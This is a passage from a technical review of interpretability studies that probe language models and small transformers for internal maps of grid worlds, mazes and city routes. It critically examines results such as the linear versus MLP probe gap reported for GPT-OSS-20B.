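| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 63.1% |

An intersection counts as decoded if at least 90% of identifications are correct, and as a successful teleport target if more than half of the edits work.

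The random-walk model had an accurate map even though its routes suggested a broken one. It made an illegal move on 8.5% of rides in a test with distant destinations, but Beckmann and colleagues could decode the taxi's intersection with 99% accuracy. They trace most of the illegal moves to moments when the signal for the current intersection was weak and signals for other intersections interfered with it. Bad routes are therefore not enough to infer that a model lacks a map, which is the inference Li and colleagues made with their mazes.

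Factors other than the type of route could also explain the differences in the table. The shortest-path model has 12 layers instead of 48, and its training text was about a fortieth as long as the random-walk model's. The noisy model is a better comparison because it is the same size as the random-walk model and processed more text in total, 8.4 billion tokens against 4.7 billion, although it went through a shorter text five times. Model size doesn't seem to explain the differences, since a random-walk model with 88 million parameters reached 99.7% on the same decoding measure.

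The shortest-path model does have some information about position. In a separate experiment, a trained linear probe identified the model's current intersection 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the method of averages. But edits along the probe's directions worked only 20.5% of the time, compared with 35.5% for the method of averages. The model had most of the information about its position but used it less consistently.

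### What the next move depends on

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) specifies exactly what a model needs to know to predict well, which neither of these comparisons does. It uses walks simple enough for exact calculation. A walker starts at (0,0), makes 20 moves and must finish at a fixed endpoint, with all valid routes equally likely. The researchers trained transformers with one or two layers to predict the next move from up to 8 earlier ones.

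Suppose the walker has to return to (0,0). Write *u* = *x* + *y* and *v* = *x* − *y* for its current position, and τ for the number of moves left. Every move changes *u* and *v* by +1 or −1. If Δ*u* and Δ*v* are those changes, the probability of a move is

P = ¼ (1 − Δ*u* · *u*/τ)(1 − Δ*v* · *v*/τ)

After 8 moves, a walker at (2,0) has *u* = *v* = 2 and τ = 12. It moves left, towards home, with probability 34%, right with probability 17%, and up or down with probability 24% each. The order of the first 8 moves makes no difference. A perfect predictor needs only the position and time to predict the next move and all later moves.

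The transformers learned these quantities in slightly different form, as *x*/*t*, *y*/*t* and log *t*, where *t* is the number of moves so far. Attention gives nearly equal weight to all earlier moves, and each move contributes a vector, with left opposite right and up opposite down. The average of these vectors is the walker's displacement divided by *t*. For example, after right, right, up, left, the walker is at (1,1) and the average is (¼, ¼). The time comes from a second set of vectors, one for each position in the text.

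A probe can decode a feature that makes up only a small part of an activation, so the researchers also reversed the fit and predicted the activations from the three features. The features accounted for 86% to 99% of the variation after the attention step, so the map made up most of the activation at that stage.

They repeated the experiment with two possible endpoints and with obstacles. The activations after attention stayed very similar across the first two tasks and the better-trained obstacle models, at 0.95 to 0.97 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. They diverged after the MLP step, and by the output they followed the probabilities of the next move, which differ from task to task. So position and time, which determine the whole future, shape the geometry first, and the next-move probabilities shape it deeper in the network.

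The obstacle task distinguishes between the two statistics. At (−2,0), (0,0) and (2,0), obstacles block left and right, and the walker goes up or down with equal probability. A model that encoded only the next move's probabilities could represent these three cells identically. After the attention step, the transformers still represented them differently.

How clearly the map stands out also depends on the architecture. The researchers trained 60 recurrent networks, which process one token at a time and carry forward a running summary, on the same walks. These networks predicted about as well as the transformers, and probes could decode the coordinates from them too, but the coordinates accounted for only 48% to 79% of the variation in their activations. Good prediction requires the coordinate information, but not a separate stage in which the map is so prominent.

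### When a map appears

The models jirpy, Stan and Terry all learned from shortest paths and encoded their mazes, so random walks aren't the only training data that can produce a map. Rewarding only the path can't by itself explain a missing map either, since jirpy was trained that way too.

A better explanation is that a map appears when the next token often depends on the layout and no simpler rule predicts it. At a fork in a maze, the right move depends on walls that may be far away. On a random walk through Manhattan, the taxi may take any legal turn, so the model needs information about which turns are legal at each intersection. On a shortest path, the taxi mostly keeps heading towards its destination, so the direction of the destination is a good predictor of the next move. Beckmann and colleagues found that the activations of the shortest-path taxi models encoded this direction and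 that editing the encoding changed the taxi's course, although the intersections were hard to decode. Hallway, which could follow corridors, fits the same pattern.

This hypothesis fits the cases, but no single experiment has isolated it. "Map" also means different things across the cases: walls for the maze models, coordinates for the foraging model and the grid walkers, and the current intersection for the taxi models.

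Even under favourable conditions, a model needs enough training and enough layers to form a map. When Beckmann and colleagues trained their own random-walk taxi model, they could decode only 8.8% of intersections to their 90% standard after 1,500 training steps, and 95.1% after 30,000. The model learned which moves were legal and the direction of the goal before it could reliably tell intersections apart. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers improved taxi models substantially, while widening the layers brought almost no gain.

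GPT-OSS-20B is most like the maze models in that each prompt gives it a complete new layout. But it is unknown whether its training ever favoured a map over simpler rules, so what its activations encode cannot be inferred from the results on small transformers.

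## Decoding a map of the grid from a general-purpose model

Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to label every cell of a board from GPT-OSS-20B's activations, recorded just after the model had processed the prompt. The probe labelled about 70% of cells correctly. It usually located the agent and the goal approximately, but marked several cells for each and made many mistakes about walls.

### Where to take the activations

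A probe that decoded "wall" at a wall's own token would only recover the input. A token halfway through the board has no information about the rows below it, so information about the whole board is available only at tokens after the board.

Arghal and colleagues decode the map from the last three tokens before the model starts to reason. These are a marker that closes the user's turn, a marker that opens the next turn, and the word "assistant". All three belong to the chat template, the fixed text that software wraps around every message. They are identical in every prompt, so a map decoded there comes from information that the model has carried to the end of the prompt.

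The prompt contains a 4×5 example board after the instructions, with its agent at (2,1) and its goal at (1,3), and the real board at the end. The model has to distinguish the two. Decoding the example doesn't help the probe, because the example is the same in every prompt.

A drawback of probing these positions is that the model does not need a map there. The next token is always more formatting, which the model can predict without knowing the board, and every token of its written reasoning can attend directly to the cells in the prompt. If a probe finds a map at the end of the prompt, the model has gathered the information before it needed to, but if the probe finds none, the model may still work out the layout elsewhere, or only when it starts to reason.

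### From an activation to a board

The procedure for one board is as follows:

1. Run GPT-OSS-20B on the prompt and record the residual stream at the three template tokens, at layers 7, 15 and 23. The model has 24 layers, so these are an early, a middle and a late layer.
2. Attach the coordinates (*x*, *y*) of one cell to an activation, which makes an input of 2,882 numbers.
3. Feed this input to the probe, which gives a probability for each of five labels: agent, goal, wall, open and padding.
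4. Keep the most probable label.
5. Repeat with the same activation and the coordinates of the next cell until every cell has a label.

The probe is an MLP with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. Arghal and colleagues normalise the inputs and train the probe with weight decay, which discourages memorising by keeping the weights small. In the data they released, the training set contains a single step from each run, while the test set contains complete runs.

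One probe handles all the cells because its hidden units can compare the coordinates with the activation. Suppose that weighted sums of the activation's entries give the agent's column *a* and row *b*, and that the probe receives column *x* and row *y*. Four hidden units can then compute

ReLU(a − x), ReLU(x − a), ReLU(b − y), ReLU(y − b)

The outputs of four units can add up to |*a* − *x*| + |*b* − *y*|, the Manhattan distance between the agent and a given cell. The output layer then only has to give "agent" a higher score when this sum is small. Four more units can do the same for the goal.

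Walls are harder to decode than the agent's position. A few numbers can locate the agent, but to represent the walls, the activation must hold separate information about each cell inside the outer wall, and the probe has to select the information for the right coordinates. A 15×15 board has 169 such cells, which leaves about six hidden units for each. A probe of this design may therefore be better at locating single objects than at reproducing a layout, even if the activation encodes both equally well.

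Padding lets the same probe work on boards of all five sizes. A 7×7 board has 49 cells, and the other 176 positions in a 15×15 square get the label "padding". Position (10,10) is padding on a small board but may be a wall or an open cell on a large one, so the probe also has to decode the size of the board.

The agent and the goal take up only two of the 225 cells on the largest boards. A probe that never predicted "agent" would make just one mistake per board, so ordinary training does little to make it detect the agent. In the code that Arghal and colleagues released, the example command for preparing training data balances the classes within each run. A common way to do this is upsampling, or repeating the rare examples until they match the common ones in number. After balancing, the probe can't do well in training without detecting the agent and the goal, but it also becomes much more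 likely to label cells as one or the other.

### What the probe recovers

These results are for the single probe trained on all sizes, using layer 15 activations from before reasoning. Each pair of numbers gives recall, then precision.

| Board size | 7×7 | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all cells | 72.4% | 69.4% | 74.7% | 70.7% | 69.0% |
| Wall | 83 / 83 | 71 / 85 | 68 / 87 | 69 / 78 | 67 / 74 |
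| Open | 52 / 81 | 66 / 74 | 81 / 74 | 72 / 75 | 71 / 74 |
| Agent | 100 / 20 | 99 / 13 | 85 / 21 | 71 / 18 | 72 / 12 |
| Goal | 99 / 30 | 93 / 18 | 83 / 15 | 94 / 9 | 87 / 7 |

Arghal and colleagues give the best accuracy as 75.7%, on 11×11 boards, in the text of their paper, but as 74.7% in their chart and in their poster at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The lower number is probably right, since they round the figure to 75% elsewhere. A linear probe with the same inputs scored no more than 39.1% at any board size.

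The probe's recall for the agent and the goal is high, but its precision is very low. Dividing recall by precision gives the average number of cells the probe marks as each. On 15×15 boards, it marks about 6 cells as the agent and 12 as the goal. On 7×7 boards, it marks about 5 and 3.

Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes a coarse spatial map, with approximate positions for the agent and the goal but little detail about walls. They base this partly on the probe's lower recall for walls. But comparing recall unfairly favors the goal, because the probe has several chances to hit the one cell that contains the goal and only one chance to label each wall. Precision is higher for walls (74% to 87%) than for the goal (7% to 30%). Wall recall also isn't consistently lower than recall for open cells.

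The errors on the largest boards are a better reason to doubt the layout. At 69.0% accuracy, about 70 of the 225 cells have the wrong label. The surplus agent and goal marks account for about 17 of these. Nearly all the rest, more than 50 cells, are walls labelled as open or open cells labelled as walls. The interior is probably less accurate than the average, because the scores include the outer wall, which is in the same place on every board of a given size. Anyone planning a route on such a map would often run into walls missing from the map or avoid open passages.

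Arghal and colleagues report no baseline showing how much of this 70% the probe could have reached without the activations.

### What "coarse" means in cells

Suppose that a probe marks the agent's true cell on a 15×15 board and all eight cells around it, and labels everything else correctly:

```
_ _ _ _ _
_ A A A _
_ A A A _
_ A A A _
_ _ _ _ _
```

The agent is in the middle of the block. Recall for the agent is 100%, because the true cell has the right label. Precision is 1 in 9, or 11%. Only eight labels are wrong, so accuracy over the whole board is 217 out of 225, or 96%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well the probe locates the agent. The average Manhattan distance from the nine marked cells to the true one is 1.33, since four are one step away and the four at the corners are two steps away.

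Arghal and colleagues measure location in two ways. They check how often the cell with the highest probability of being the agent (or the goal) is the right one, and they average the distance from the marked cells to the true position:

| Board size | 7×7 | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: most probable cell is correct | 83% | 45% | 42% | 27% | 40% |
| Goal: most probable cell is correct | 80% | 52% | 37% | 40% | 20% |
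| Agent: mean distance of marked cells | 1.04 | 1.39 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 1.62 |
| Goal: mean distance of marked cells | 0.78 | 1.14 | 1.45 | 1.81 | 2.33 |

The paper is inconsistent about the largest boards. Arghal and colleagues write that the most probable cell stays less than 2 from the true location even at 15×15, but the table they cite gives 2.33 for the goal at that size. The table probably covers every cell the probe labels as goal. They describe it that way later in the paper, where they also say that the average is below 2 on all boards except the 15×15 ones. The claim about the single most probable cell could then be true even though the average for all the marked cells is 2.33.

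Either way, the probe locates the goal less precisely as the boards grow. On 15×15 boards it marks about 12 cells, at a mean distance of 2.33 from the goal. A diamond of 13 cells centered on the goal would have a mean distance of 1.54, so the marked cells must be more scattered than that or lie mostly to one side of the goal, as they would if the goal were in a corner.

The blur comes partly from the language model and partly from how the probe is trained. Suppose the activation narrows the agent's position down to nine equally likely cells, and the other eight are open. A probe trained on the natural mix of cells would label all nine "open", because each has an eight in nine chance of being open. Now suppose that upsampling makes each agent example count 100 times, to match 100 open cells on the board. The odds for each of the nine cells become 100 to 8 in favour of "agent", so the probe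 would label all nine "agent". Recall for the agent would rise from 0% to 100%, with 11% precision, even though the activation is the same.

The most probable cell is a better guide, because balancing raises the probability of "agent" for all nine cells and does not necessarily change their order. On 15×15 boards, this cell is correct 40% of the time for the agent and 20% for the goal. Picking at random among the marked cells would be correct only about 12% and 7% of the time, which is the precision for each. The probe has therefore recovered more about both positions than the map of labels shows.

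A small error in locating the goal can matter a great deal in a maze, because neighboring cells separated by a wall may be far apart by the shortest route. An agent that headed for a cell next to the goal would make nearly all the right moves on an open board, but in a dense maze it might take the wrong branch at the first fork.

### Three layers compared

Arghal and colleagues trained MLP probes on each of the three layers for 11×11 boards. The pairs again give recall and then precision.

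| Layer | Accuracy | Wall | Open | Agent | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 71% | 68 / 88 | 74 / 76 | 84 / 9 | 85 / 11 |
| 15 | 75% | 68 / 87 | 81 / 74 | 85 / 21 | 83 / 15 |
| 23 | 70% | 77 / 79 | 63 / 79 | 83 / 11 | 72 / 9 |

The probe is most accurate at layer 15, but the layers differ most clearly in how narrowly it locates the agent. Its recall for the agent is about the same at all three layers, while the average number of cells it marks is about nine at layer 7, four at layer 15, and between seven and eight at layer 23. The goal's neighbourhood is already decodable at layer 7.

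Arghal and colleagues suggest that spatial information is most explicit in the middle of the network and that later layers turn it into other features. The readout position may explain the decline more specifically. The last layers help predict the next token, which at these positions is formatting, so they don't need to preserve information about the board. The pattern might be different at a token where the model was about to write a move.

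Three layers are too few to locate the peak, which could be anywhere between layers 8 and 22. A drop of five percentage points could also be partly due to chance differences in how well each probe trained. Arghal and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs.

### A separate probe for each size

Is the blur a property of the activations or of the probe? One way to find out is to make the probe's job easier. Arghal and colleagues trained a separate MLP probe for each board size, which removes the need for padding:

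| Board size | 7×7 | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all cells | 89% | 79% | 72% | 71% | 70% |
| Agent | 99 / 81 | 97 / 61 | 59 / 24 | 55 / 22 | 44 / 13 |
| Goal | 99 / 79 | 93 / 60 | 50 / 20 | 40 / 14 | 41 / 10 |

On 7×7 boards, accuracy rises from 72% to 89%, and precision for the agent rises from 20% to 81%. The probe now marks slightly more than one cell as the agent on average, down from five. It also decodes the layout much better, with recall for open cells rising from 52% to 93%. The activations must therefore have held a fairly precise map of the small boards, which the probe for all sizes failed to recover.

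On boards of 11×11 and above, the specialised probes give no such improvement. Their accuracy is about the same as the general probe's, and they mark fewer cells but miss the right one more often. At 15×15, their recall for the agent is 44%, compared with 72% for the general probe. This could mean the model encodes large boards less precisely, which would fit its worse navigation on them. But the specialised probes have less varied training data than the general one, and a large board has many more cells to distinguish with the same 1,024 hidden units. Training probes with more hidden units on more boards would help separate these explanations, because if precision kept improving, the probe would be the limit.

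Arghal and colleagues chose the general probe for their main experiments because it works on any board and the differences in performance were uneven. The choice is reasonable for comparing board sizes, but it makes the map of the smallest boards look much coarser than necessary.

### The same position in different text formats

All these results come from one model and one way of writing the board. Martorell (2025), in *From Text to Space*, varied the text instead. The model was LLaMA-3.1-8B, from Meta, and the boards were 5×5, with an agent and a goal but no walls. Martorell wrote each board in six formats that contain the same information:

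| Type | Formats |
|---|---|
| Cartesian | Coordinates in JSON (a standard data format); chess notation |
| Topographic | Grid of symbols; grid of words |
| Textual | Prose description by row; prose description by column |

For each layer and format, Martorell fitted a linear regression that predicts 50 numbers from the activations. The first 25 indicate whether the agent is in each cell, and the other 25 indicate whether the goal is. Each cell has its own set of weights, so the regression does not take coordinates as input.

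The predictions were best in the early or middle layers for every format. For the Cartesian and textual formats, *R*² peaked around layer 5, dipped, and recovered a little in the final layers. For the topographic formats, it peaked around layer 10 and then declined steadily. This may be because a Cartesian prompt states the agent's coordinates, while in a grid of symbols the model has to work them out from the position of the agent's symbol in the text.

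GPT-OSS-20B received a grid of symbols, so the topographic curve is the closest comparison. A peak around layer 10 would have fallen between the layers Arghal and colleagues tested. But the two models differ in depth and training, so there is no reason to expect them to peak at the same layer number.

Martorell reports that every layer did better than regressions fitted to shuffled data (p < .001), but each comparison used only 10 shuffles. A standard permutation test with 10 shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09, so the reported value must rest on a further assumption about how the shuffled scores are distributed.

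Martorell then trained the regression on one format and tested it on another. Performance fell sharply, though less between two formats of the same type, such as JSON and chess notation. Transfer was generally better in the last layer than on average across layers. In that layer, the second-best result for each format came from the other format of its type, but only tests on the same format were significantly better than shuffled data. Martorell concludes that the encoding of the grid is mostly specific to the format, though formats of the same type may share some component.

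This failure is internal evidence for the format-dependence that Li and colleagues inferred from maze scores, but it is weaker than it looks because a constant offset sharply lowers *R*². The agent is in any given cell about 4% of the time, so the variance of each target is about 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.038. If changing the format shifted every prediction by 0.2 and altered nothing else, the squared error would be 0.04 and *R*² would fall below zero, even though the regression still ranked the cells perfectly. Subtracting each format's average activation before testing would show how much of the failure comes from such shifts.

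Martorell also looked for format-independent information in individual units, which are single numbers within a layer's activations. Place cells, neurons in the rat hippocampus that are each active when the animal is in a particular location, inspired this search. Martorell tested whether each unit's value predicted the agent's presence in each of the 25 grid cells, then corrected for the very large number of tests. Martorell also looked for units that correlated with the agent's row, column or presence at the border under all six formats.

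Martorell reports finding such units, mainly in the intermediate layers. Some of the units in the middle layers were also more active when the model answered unrelated spatial questions. This suggests that LLaMA-3.1-8B represents some spatial information in the same form across texts, but that the form of most of it varies with the text. However, a statistically significant correlation can be weak, and the number of significant units doesn't show how accurately the agent's location could be decoded from all of them together.

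The format also strongly affected behaviour. LLaMA-3.1-8B reached the goal in 66% of trials with JSON. Its best result outside the Cartesian formats was 30%, with the grid of symbols. Martorell could decode the board's configuration to some extent under all six formats, including those in which the model usually failed.

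## Telling a linear encoding from a nonlinear one

Researchers usually call an encoding linear if a linear probe can decode the fact in question, and nonlinear if only an MLP probe can.

If a linear probe succeeds, the information is linearly encoded almost by definition. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, from an interpretability group at Northeastern University, explains that a high score means a simple linear transformation can extract the information. It is riskier to infer a nonlinear encoding from a linear probe's failure, because the researchers may have chosen unsuitable labels or given the probe inputs that it can't combine.

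Whether an encoding is linear affects how to edit a model's map. If the model encodes the agent's column linearly, adding a multiple of one fixed vector should move the encoded agent sideways, whatever else is on the board. If the encoding is nonlinear, the right edit may depend on the rest of the activation.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

The best-known example of unsuitable labels comes from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on lists of moves and probed it for the content of each cell: black, white or empty. They needed nonlinear probes to decode the board well, so the encoding looked nonlinear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) decoded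 the board with linear probes after changing the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", as seen by the player whose turn it is.

Simple algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let *m* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is.

| About to move | Owner of the disc | *m* | *t* | *m* × *t* | Colour |
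|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | +1 | +1 | +1 | Black |
| Black | Opponent | −1 | +1 | −1 | White |
| White | Player to move | +1 | −1 | −1 | White |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | +1 | Black |

The colour is the product of *m* and *t*. If the activation has one direction for *m* and another for *t*, a linear probe can decode the owner of every disc but not its colour, for the same reason that it couldn't decode whether the agent and the goal were in the same half of the board. An MLP probe can compute the product, so it can decode both.

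The linear probe for colour would still classify empty cells correctly, because whether a cell is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is. Its overall score would therefore be mediocre rather than very poor, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model's map of the board was imprecise.

It makes sense for a model to encode who owns each disc rather than its colour. A legal move in Othello has to trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. A model that encodes discs as "mine" and "yours" can use one rule for both players instead of a separate rule for each colour.

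So whether an encoding is linear depends on the choice of labels. If the activations encoded colour and whose turn it is instead, a linear probe could recover "black" but not "mine".

A simple check for this kind of problem is to hold the suspected second factor fixed. On positions where Black is about to move, *t* is always +1 and colour equals *m*, so a linear probe trained only on those positions should succeed. In a grid world, the analogous check would be to train a separate linear probe for each board size, or for boards with the goal on one particular side of the agent.

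### The gap in GPT-OSS-20B

Arghal and colleagues, whose probe design was loosely inspired by the Othello work, trained linear and MLP probes on the same activations from GPT-OSS-20B. These are the shares of cells that each probe labelled correctly:

| Board size | 7×7 | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 20.3% | 28.7% | 31.6% | 27.6% | 39.1% | 29.5% |
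| MLP probe | 72.4% | 69.4% | 74.7% | 70.7% | 69.0% | 71.2% |

The paper's text compares 39.1% for the linear probe with 75.7% for the MLP probe and describes both as coming from the same setting. According to its chart, however, the linear probe scores 39.1% on 15×15 boards, while the MLP probe's best score is on 11×11 boards. The gap on boards of the same size is between 30 and 52 percentage points, so the mix-up doesn't exaggerate it.

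Arghal and colleagues write that the gap suggests a nonlinear encoding. In the abstract, they state as a finding that the model "non-linearly encodes a coarse spatial map", and they repeat this as a key finding on their conference poster. The README file of their code has a different abstract, in which they write that both linear and MLP probes uncover part of the layout.

The linear probe's scores are strangely low. Every board has one agent and one goal, so walls and open cells make up at least 47 of every 49 cells, and the more common of the two must account for at least 48% of all cells. A probe that always predicted the more common label would score higher than the linear probe on every board size.

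This comparison assumes that accuracy is the share of all cells classified correctly, and the MLP probe's results support that. On 7×7 boards, its recall averages about 84% across the four kinds of cell, but its reported accuracy is 72.4%, which is consistent with counting every cell equally on a board made up almost entirely of walls and open cells.

The score of 20.3% is probably due to the balanced training data, which leads a probe that can't locate the agent to scatter rare labels across the board. A lack of linear information can't explain the score, because a linear probe could match the constant guess by setting all its weights to zero and keeping only its bias terms. The balancing doesn't explain the gap between the linear and MLP probes, since the MLP probe was trained under the same conditions and did much better. But because of the balancing, 39.1% isn't an estimate of how much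 of the board is linearly decodable.

### What a linear probe can't do with coordinates

The gap has a simpler explanation in the way the probes receive a cell's position. With the activation *h* and the coordinates (*x*, *y*) as input, the linear probe gives each label *c* the score

s<sub>c</sub> = w<sub>c</sub> · h + a<sub>c</sub>x + b<sub>c</sub>y + k<sub>c</sub>

Subtracting the score for "agent" from the score for "open" gives the log-odds of the two labels:

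D(x, y) = u · h + ax + by + k

The probe scores "open" higher than "agent" when *D* is positive and lower when *D* is negative. Within a board, *h* is the same for every cell, so *u* · *h* shifts *D* by the same amount everywhere. The numbers *a* and *b* are fixed after training, so they are the same for every board, and no term in *D* combines the activation with the coordinates.

Suppose two neighbouring cells in a row are at *x* = 1 and *x* = 2. On one board, the agent is in the left cell and the right cell is open. To label both correctly, the probe needs *D* to be negative at 1 and positive at 2, so *a* has to be positive. On another board, the agent is in the right cell and the left cell is open, so *a* has to be negative. No single value of *a* works for both boards, so the probe must get at least one cell wrong, however clearly the activation encodes the agent's position.

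Now put the agent in the middle of a corridor of three cells:

```
x:  1 2 3
    _ A _
```

Because *D* is a straight line in *x*, its value in the middle is the average of its values at the ends:

D(2) = ½ (D(1) + D(3))

If the probe labels both ends "open", *D*(1) and *D*(3) are positive, so *D*(2) is positive too and the probe scores "open" above "agent" in the middle cell. It therefore can't label all three cells correctly. Because this failure occurs within a single board, even a probe trained only on that board would fail.

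The failure occurs even when the encoding is simple. Suppose the activation has three entries, one per cell, each equal to 1 if the agent is in that cell and 0 otherwise. A separate linear probe for each cell would need only one entry and never make a mistake. The encoding is therefore linear, yet the linear probe with coordinates as input still fails on the corridor.

The same reasoning applies to every label. The cells that receive a given label on one board always form a convex region, so if two cells have the label, every cell on the straight line between them has it too. The first and last cells of every row are outer walls, so a probe that labelled both correctly would have to label the whole row "wall". On an open 7×7 board, the probe could label one side of the border "wall" and everything else "open", which would be right for 32 of the 49 cells but would miss most of the other three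 sides.

Padding adds to the linear probe's difficulty on the smaller boards. A 7×7 board sits in one corner of the 15×15 square, so its padding forms an L, which is not convex. The positions (7,0) and (0,7) are both padding, but the line between them passes through six cells of the board, from (6,1) to (1,6). Parallel lines further out pass through the remaining cells on that side of the board's diagonal. A linear probe that labelled all the padding correctly would therefore also label 21 of the 49 real cells "padding". Only the 15×15 boards have no padding, and the linear probe did best on those.

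An MLP probe avoids these problems because its hidden units can combine the activation with the coordinates. It should therefore beat the linear probe by a wide margin whether the model's encoding is nonlinear or perfectly linear, so the gap between the two probes in GPT-OSS-20B is almost no evidence either way.

The argument depends on the input format given in the paper. The README doesn't specify the numerical form of the coordinates. If the code gives each row and each column its own entry instead of using raw numbers, the probe could learn a border, and the corridor argument would no longer hold. The two-cell argument would still hold, because each cell would add a fixed amount to *D* and the order of the cells would be the same on every board. Arghal and colleagues rescale the inputs before training, but this makes no difference if each entry is rescaled separately.

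Anyone with the code could test the explanation directly by replacing the activation with the true board, written as one number for every combination of cell and label. This encoding is linear by construction. If the same linear probe still scored between 20% and 40%, its low score on GPT-OSS-20B would probably be due more to the probe than to the model.

### Fairer tests

A fair comparison would use two probes that differ only in whether they have a hidden layer. The simplest version has a separate linear probe and a separate MLP probe for each cell, both with only the activation as input. Ivanitskiy and colleagues used per-cell linear probes on their maze transformers, and Martorell's regressions on LLaMA-3.1-8B also had separate weights for each cell.

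The MLP probe that Arghal and colleagues used has 2.96 million parameters, while the single linear probe with coordinates has only 14,415. Using a separate linear probe for each of the 225 cells of a 15×15 board would also remove most of this difference in size, because those probes would have about 3.24 million parameters in total.

Per-cell probes need more boards, though. One board provides 225 training examples for a probe that takes coordinates, but only one for each per-cell probe. With 2,880 weights and a constant, a linear probe can usually separate any 2,881 activations into two groups, even if the labels are random. A per-cell probe trained on 2,000 boards could therefore get a perfect training score even if the activations held no information about its cell. The researchers would need many thousands of boards, strong weight decay and a test on new boards. This is practical for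 activations taken before reasoning, since the model only has to process each prompt once, without writing anything.

A bilinear probe is another option. It multiplies the activation by the coordinates:

s<sub>c</sub> = w<sub>c</sub> · h + x(p<sub>c</sub> · h) + y(q<sub>c</sub> · h) + a<sub>c</sub>x + b<sub>c</sub>y + k<sub>c</sub>

The slope in *x* is now *p<sub>c</sub>* · *h* + *a<sub>c</sub>*, which can be positive on one board and negative on another. This solves the two-cell problem. But with raw coordinates, the score for any one board is still a straight line in *x*, so the probe still fails on the three-cell corridor.

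The solution is to replace *x* and *y* with a list that has one entry per cell, with 1 for the cell in question and 0 for the others. A bilinear probe with this input is equivalent to a set of linear probes, one per cell. The researchers could also reduce the training data needed by making all the cells share a small number of directions in the activation, while letting each cell weight them differently. With 64 shared directions, the probe would have about 256,000 weights instead of 3.24 million.

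| Probe | Agent on either side of an open cell | Agent between two open cells |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, raw coordinates | Fails | Fails |
| Bilinear, raw coordinates | Can succeed | Fails |
| Bilinear, one entry per cell | Can succeed | Can succeed |
| Separate linear probe per cell | Can succeed | Can succeed |
| MLP, raw coordinates | Can succeed | Can succeed |

Even per-cell probes can miss a linear encoding. Suppose the activation encodes the agent's column as a single number, *z*, equal to 1, 2 or 3. A linear probe for whether the agent is in column 2 would have to output yes at 2 and no at both 1 and 3, which a single threshold on *z* cannot do. This is the corridor problem with the activation on the axis instead of the cell's position.

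For the agent and the goal, then, it is better to ask a single question with one answer per cell: which cell contains the agent? A linear probe can solve this by giving column *j* the score

s<sub>j</sub> = jz − j²/2

When *z* is 2, the three columns score 1.5, 2 and 1.5, so column 2 wins. The same scoring rule picks column 1 when *z* is 1 and column 3 when *z* is 3. Researchers could also use linear regression to predict the agent's row and column directly, as Baumgartner and colleagues did for their foraging model. Neither method works for walls, which need the per-cell probes because a board has many of them.

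If linear probes of these kinds came close to the MLP probe's 70% on GPT-OSS-20B, the claim that the encoding is nonlinear would be wrong, at least for the part of the map that anyone has decoded. If they scored well below that even with plenty of boards, and per-cell MLP probes did not, the claim would have support. The outcome might also differ between labels. The agent's position could be encoded linearly while the walls were not, and an average over all cells would hide that because most cells are walls or open.

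### Distance to the goal

Arghal and colleagues also ran a comparison that avoids the problem with coordinates. They trained linear and MLP probes to predict the length of the shortest route from the agent to the goal, as computed by A*. Each board has one such distance, so the probes don't need an input that specifies a cell.

| Probe | Activations | Mean error (moves) | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
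| Linear | Before reasoning | 3.40 | 0.42 |
| Linear | After reasoning | 3.13 | 0.47 |
| MLP | Before reasoning | 3.16 | 0.40 |
| MLP | After reasoning | 2.67 | 0.36 |

The large gap has disappeared. The MLP probe's mean error is 7% lower than the linear probe's before reasoning and 15% lower after it, but its *R*² is worse both times. Arghal and colleagues describe the MLP probe after reasoning as the best of the four, which is true of its mean error, but its *R*² is the worst of the four.

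The two measures disagree because *R*² depends on squared errors, which give large misses much more weight. Suppose one probe is off by 3 moves on each of four boards, and another is off by 1, 1, 1 and 7. The second probe has the lower mean error, 2.5 against 3, but the higher sum of squared errors, 52 against 36. The MLP probe seems closer on typical boards and further off on a few, which could be a sign of overfitting.

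So there is little evidence that a hidden layer helps for distance. This weakens any general claim that GPT-OSS-20B encodes its environment nonlinearly, although the model could encode distance linearly and walls nonlinearly.

Neither probe predicts distance very well. An *R*² of 0.42 means that the probe's root-mean-square error is only about 24% smaller than it would be if the probe always guessed the average distance. Some of this accuracy may come from the size of the board. Routes tend to be longer on larger boards, so a probe that decoded only the size could still predict distance to some extent. Arghal and colleagues don't compare their probes with a prediction based on size. Testing the probes on boards of a single size would show whether any information about the route itself is linearly decodable.

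If the activations held the agent's and the goal's coordinates but not the distance between them, a linear probe would predict the distance poorly, because even the Manhattan distance requires absolute values. An MLP probe could compute those. The two probes' nearly equal performance may mean that the model has computed something like the distance itself, or that both probes mostly decode the board's size.

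### Linear maps in other models

Before the work on GPT-OSS-20B, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found linear representations of space and time in models trained on ordinary text. A suitable linear projection of the activations for place names gives a rough map of the world. But Paris has the same location in every prompt, so a model can learn it gradually from many documents, whereas it has to work out the layout of each new grid world from a few hundred symbols. The world map result shows that models can encode positions linearly, but not that they do so for a grid they have just been shown.

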